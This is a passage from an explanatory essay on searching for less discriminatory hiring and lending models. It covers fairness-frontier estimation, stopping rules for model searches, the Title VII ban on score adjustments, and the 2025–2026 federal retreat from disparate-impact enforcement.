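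Analysts normally catch such rules by testing them on people whose records weren't used to build them. In court no such people remain, because the plaintiff can also study the records meant for testing. A similar problem arose with the 40,320 possible orders of the eight candidates. Some have an AUC of 0.9375 and no parity gap, but only because they rank a4 above a3, which requires hindsight.

Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original in future use, with a significantly lower disparity in selection rates. When two models come from the same class, such as two logistic regressions, measuring both on representative data is a fair basis for that expectation. When a plaintiff proposes a complex neural network to replace a simple regression, the network may only have memorised the data, so the court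 has to judge case by case.

By this reasoning, members of a bonus family are easy to compare, because they differ in only one number. But the difference in disparity has to be significant, which ordinary dominance does not require.

The definition also leaves open which data to use. Suppose a firm has two models that look identical before launch and picks one at random. A year later, the records show that the other model would have been fairer. Laufer and colleagues think a court should consider only what the firm could have known when judging whether it did wrong, but should use all the data when trying to improve future decisions, and they do not resolve the tension between these aims.

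Discrimination law also considers cost, which has no axis in the plane. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) finds no consistent rule on how much cost a firm must accept. The case law suggests that firms need not bear significant costs, but also that they cannot reject an alternative just because it costs something. In 2020 the federal housing department stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 it wrote that an alternative does not fail simply because it adds some cost. Under the later statement, a slightly less accurate model could count as an alternative even though it dominates no other model.

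Choosing a model on the family frontier does not protect the employer, because the plaintiff can still propose a model from outside the family, challenge the training data or the choice of label, or propose a practice that uses no model.

### Is a fairer model always possible?

A firm might reply that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict, so no alternative exists. Laufer and colleagues calculate when that is true. They measure a selection rule's utility as the share of successful people it selects, minus λ times the share of unsuccessful people it selects. If randomised rules are allowed, a rule with equal selection rates and at least the same utility exists whenever the firm's own utility is no higher than

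U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in success rates)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower success rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of successful and unsuccessful people.

For the eight candidates with λ = 1, the threshold U* is 0.5, which is exactly the utility of the unadjusted top four. The top four with a bonus of 0.29 have the same utility and equal rates. The threshold is low because the success rates are so different, at 75% and 25%. With 100 people in each group and success rates of 30% and 25%, it rises to 0.966, and few real models come near that.

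This calculation refutes the claim that no fairer rule is mathematically possible, but it does not show that anyone could find one, because it uses outcomes that a firm learns only afterwards.

Finding the least discriminatory rule can also be hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any fairer rule of equal utility exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a firm with full information about its population can get as close to the best rule as it likes in reasonable time. So if an alternative has to beat the original by a meaningful margin, computational difficulty is a weak excuse for not finding one.

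### How long a firm must search

Training usually involves random choices, so the simplest search is for a firm to train the same kind of model many times and keep the fairest. The firm uses people's group membership only to compare the finished versions, never as an input to the model.

Laufer and colleagues tried this on the Adult income data and the German credit data. They trained 10,000 models of each type, either with new random seeds or on resampled training data, and repeatedly drew up to 100 of them. From each draw they kept the model with the smallest disparity on one set of people, then measured that model's disparity on another set. For draws of 100 on the Adult data, the table compares the chosen models with the average model.

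| Model | What varied | Change in disparity | Change in utility | Choice was also the fairest on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −0.045 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −0.017 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Seed | −0.006 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −0.010 | +0.012 | 37% |

All four reductions in disparity were statistically significant. The random forests also gained utility, so the search involved no trade-off for them. No reduction was significant on the German data set, which is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with.

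The last column is relevant to a suggestion by some legal scholars to punish firms that considered a fairer model and rejected it. But in a good-faith search with random forests, the model that turned out fairest was passed over about two times in three.

A search like this has no natural end, because the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues first posted a stopping rule in December 2025. The firm divides the cost of training one more model by the value it places on a unit of disparity, and stops when the expected gain from another model falls below that ratio.

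The firm does not know the expected gain, but it can limit it. The gain equals the chance that the next model is a new best multiplied by the average improvement when it is. That improvement cannot exceed the disparity that remains. With 95% confidence throughout the search, the chance after t models is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

The next table applies this formula to a firm whose best model so far has a disparity of 0.10.

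| Models trained | Highest chance of a new best | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 0.044 |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.0074 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.0010 |

If each model costs $10 and the firm values one percentage point of disparity at $100, its price per model is 0.001 in units of disparity, so it would stop after about 1,000 models. The limit is cautious because it has to hold however often the firm looks at its results. After 1,000 independent draws, the actual chance that the next model is a new best is about 0.1% on average. When the firm measures disparity on a finite sample, the guarantee also needs an assumption about how far the best models' disparities move back towards the average when measured on new people.

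Hays and colleagues tested the stopping rule on income, employment and mortgage data with three types of model. For each combination, they trained 5,000 models on samples of 3,000 people and repeated this 45 times. Disparity often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, the gain from each additional model was only hundredths of a percentage point. The rule usually stopped tens of models after the ideal point, and later still for logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

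All the training cost about $165, or $0.00004 per model, so a firm with data of this size could hardly use cost as an excuse. But lenders often train on hundreds of thousands of records, which makes each model more expensive and probably makes the models differ less. The certificate also covers only the training process the firm repeated, and a different set of inputs might yield a much fairer model.

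### Estimating the frontier from outside

The plaintiff carries the burden in step 3 and usually has neither the employer's data nor the money to train a large model. Cen and colleagues propose that the plaintiff estimate the frontier instead of building a rival model. If the disputed model lies far from the frontier, a less discriminatory alternative exists, even if nobody has trained one.

Their method borrows from scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as it grows. The lowest loss (prediction error) that a model can reach at a given parity gap is approximately

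loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + a curve in the gap

where N is the number of the model's parameters and D the number of training examples. The curve has three more constants. A larger model or more data shifts the whole frontier down without changing its shape, so small models can reveal the shape. The plaintiff trains small models with different penalties on unfairness, fits the seven constants, and then inserts the N and D of the disputed model. As few as seven small models are enough in principle. The employer has to hand over only test data, a small sample of its training data and those two numbers.

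The evidence so far is limited to artificial data. Cen and colleagues generated 10,000 people with 20 features each and trained models of several sizes, using 100 penalty weights with three runs each. One set of constants closely matched the frontiers for all model sizes. They varied model size but not the amount of data, and measured fairness only by whether average predictions were equal for the two groups.

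Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because the formula is an upper limit on the loss of the best models. The limit is less reliable when its constants have to be estimated. Several different sets of constants fitted the points about equally well, and two curves that agree for small models can diverge when a plaintiff extends them to a large one. They are unsure how courts would treat such evidence, but suggest that it could at least support a request for more access to the employer's model. If the plaintiff can obtain enough data, the sample-splitting test of Auerbach and colleagues provides firmer evidence.

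### Adjustments that the law forbids

Under the previous section's assumptions, the employer could lawfully use a bonus of 0.05, 0.12 or 0.29. If groups a and b are races or sexes, the law may forbid these bonuses. Section 2000e-2(l) of title 42, which Congress also added in 1991, makes it unlawful, when selecting applicants or candidates for promotion, to change anyone's score on "employment related tests" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

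The same sentence forbids different cut-off scores and any other alteration of the results on those grounds. A group bonus, a curve and geometric repair all adjust scores. Group thresholds are different cut-offs, and a merged list or a minimum share of places arguably alters the results. If the ban applies, the employer can use only the unadjusted ranking, which the filter discarded because the rankings with bonuses of 0.05 and 0.12 dominate it. A plaintiff could then hardly win step 3 by proposing one of those bonuses, since adopting it would be illegal.

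The ban covers "tests", which the subsection does not define. A written aptitude test clearly counts, but it is debatable whether a score that a model computes from a résumé does. Even if it doesn't, the employer would gain little, because subsection (m) generally makes it unlawful for any of the same traits to be a motivating factor in an employment practice, and business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination.

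Subsection (l) does not list age, disability or family income, so it does not ban bonus points for applicants from poor families or adjustments by age, though other laws may limit them. The ban also covers only employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders and prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and other traits.

Instead of adjusting scores, an employer can retrain, as in the searches above, and then apply the dominance filter to the retrained models. This gives up the main convenience of post-processing, which is getting a whole family from one model, but each retrained model applies the same scoring rule to every candidate.

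Even this route carries some risk. New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit. A model search that ends before anyone applies is less like Ricci, because no applicant has yet earned a place. But the Office of Legal Counsel now argues that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Read literally, that could cover an employer who picks one of several equally accurate models because its racial gap is the smallest.

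### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely abandoned the disparate impact doctrine. Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, directed them to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

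Lending followed in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule ending its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The bureau had earlier urged lenders to search for less discriminatory models. The rule took effect on July 21, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

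The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact standard for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). It argued that these cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

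For hiring, the central document is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026, which the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had requested. It calls the commission's guidelines on hiring tests, in force since 1978, unconstitutional. On its reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while the plaintiff must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and offer specific evidence of an equally effective alternative.

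That reading makes step 3 stricter than the housing department's 2023 statement does, because a plaintiff would need a model that dominates the employer's. If AUC measured the employer's purpose, a ranking with an AUC of 0.87 would not count as an alternative to one with 0.875, however much fairer it was.

The EEOC has begun to act on the new policy. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

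The June opinion leaves Title VII unchanged, including section 2000e-2(k), and applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact suits (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). Employers therefore have to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias, which the opinion makes harder (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). An employer that stops testing will not know whether a plaintiff could find a better model.

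State law adds to the pressure. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The article also predicted that state attorneys general or consumer groups would challenge the CFPB's rule in litigation that could last for years.
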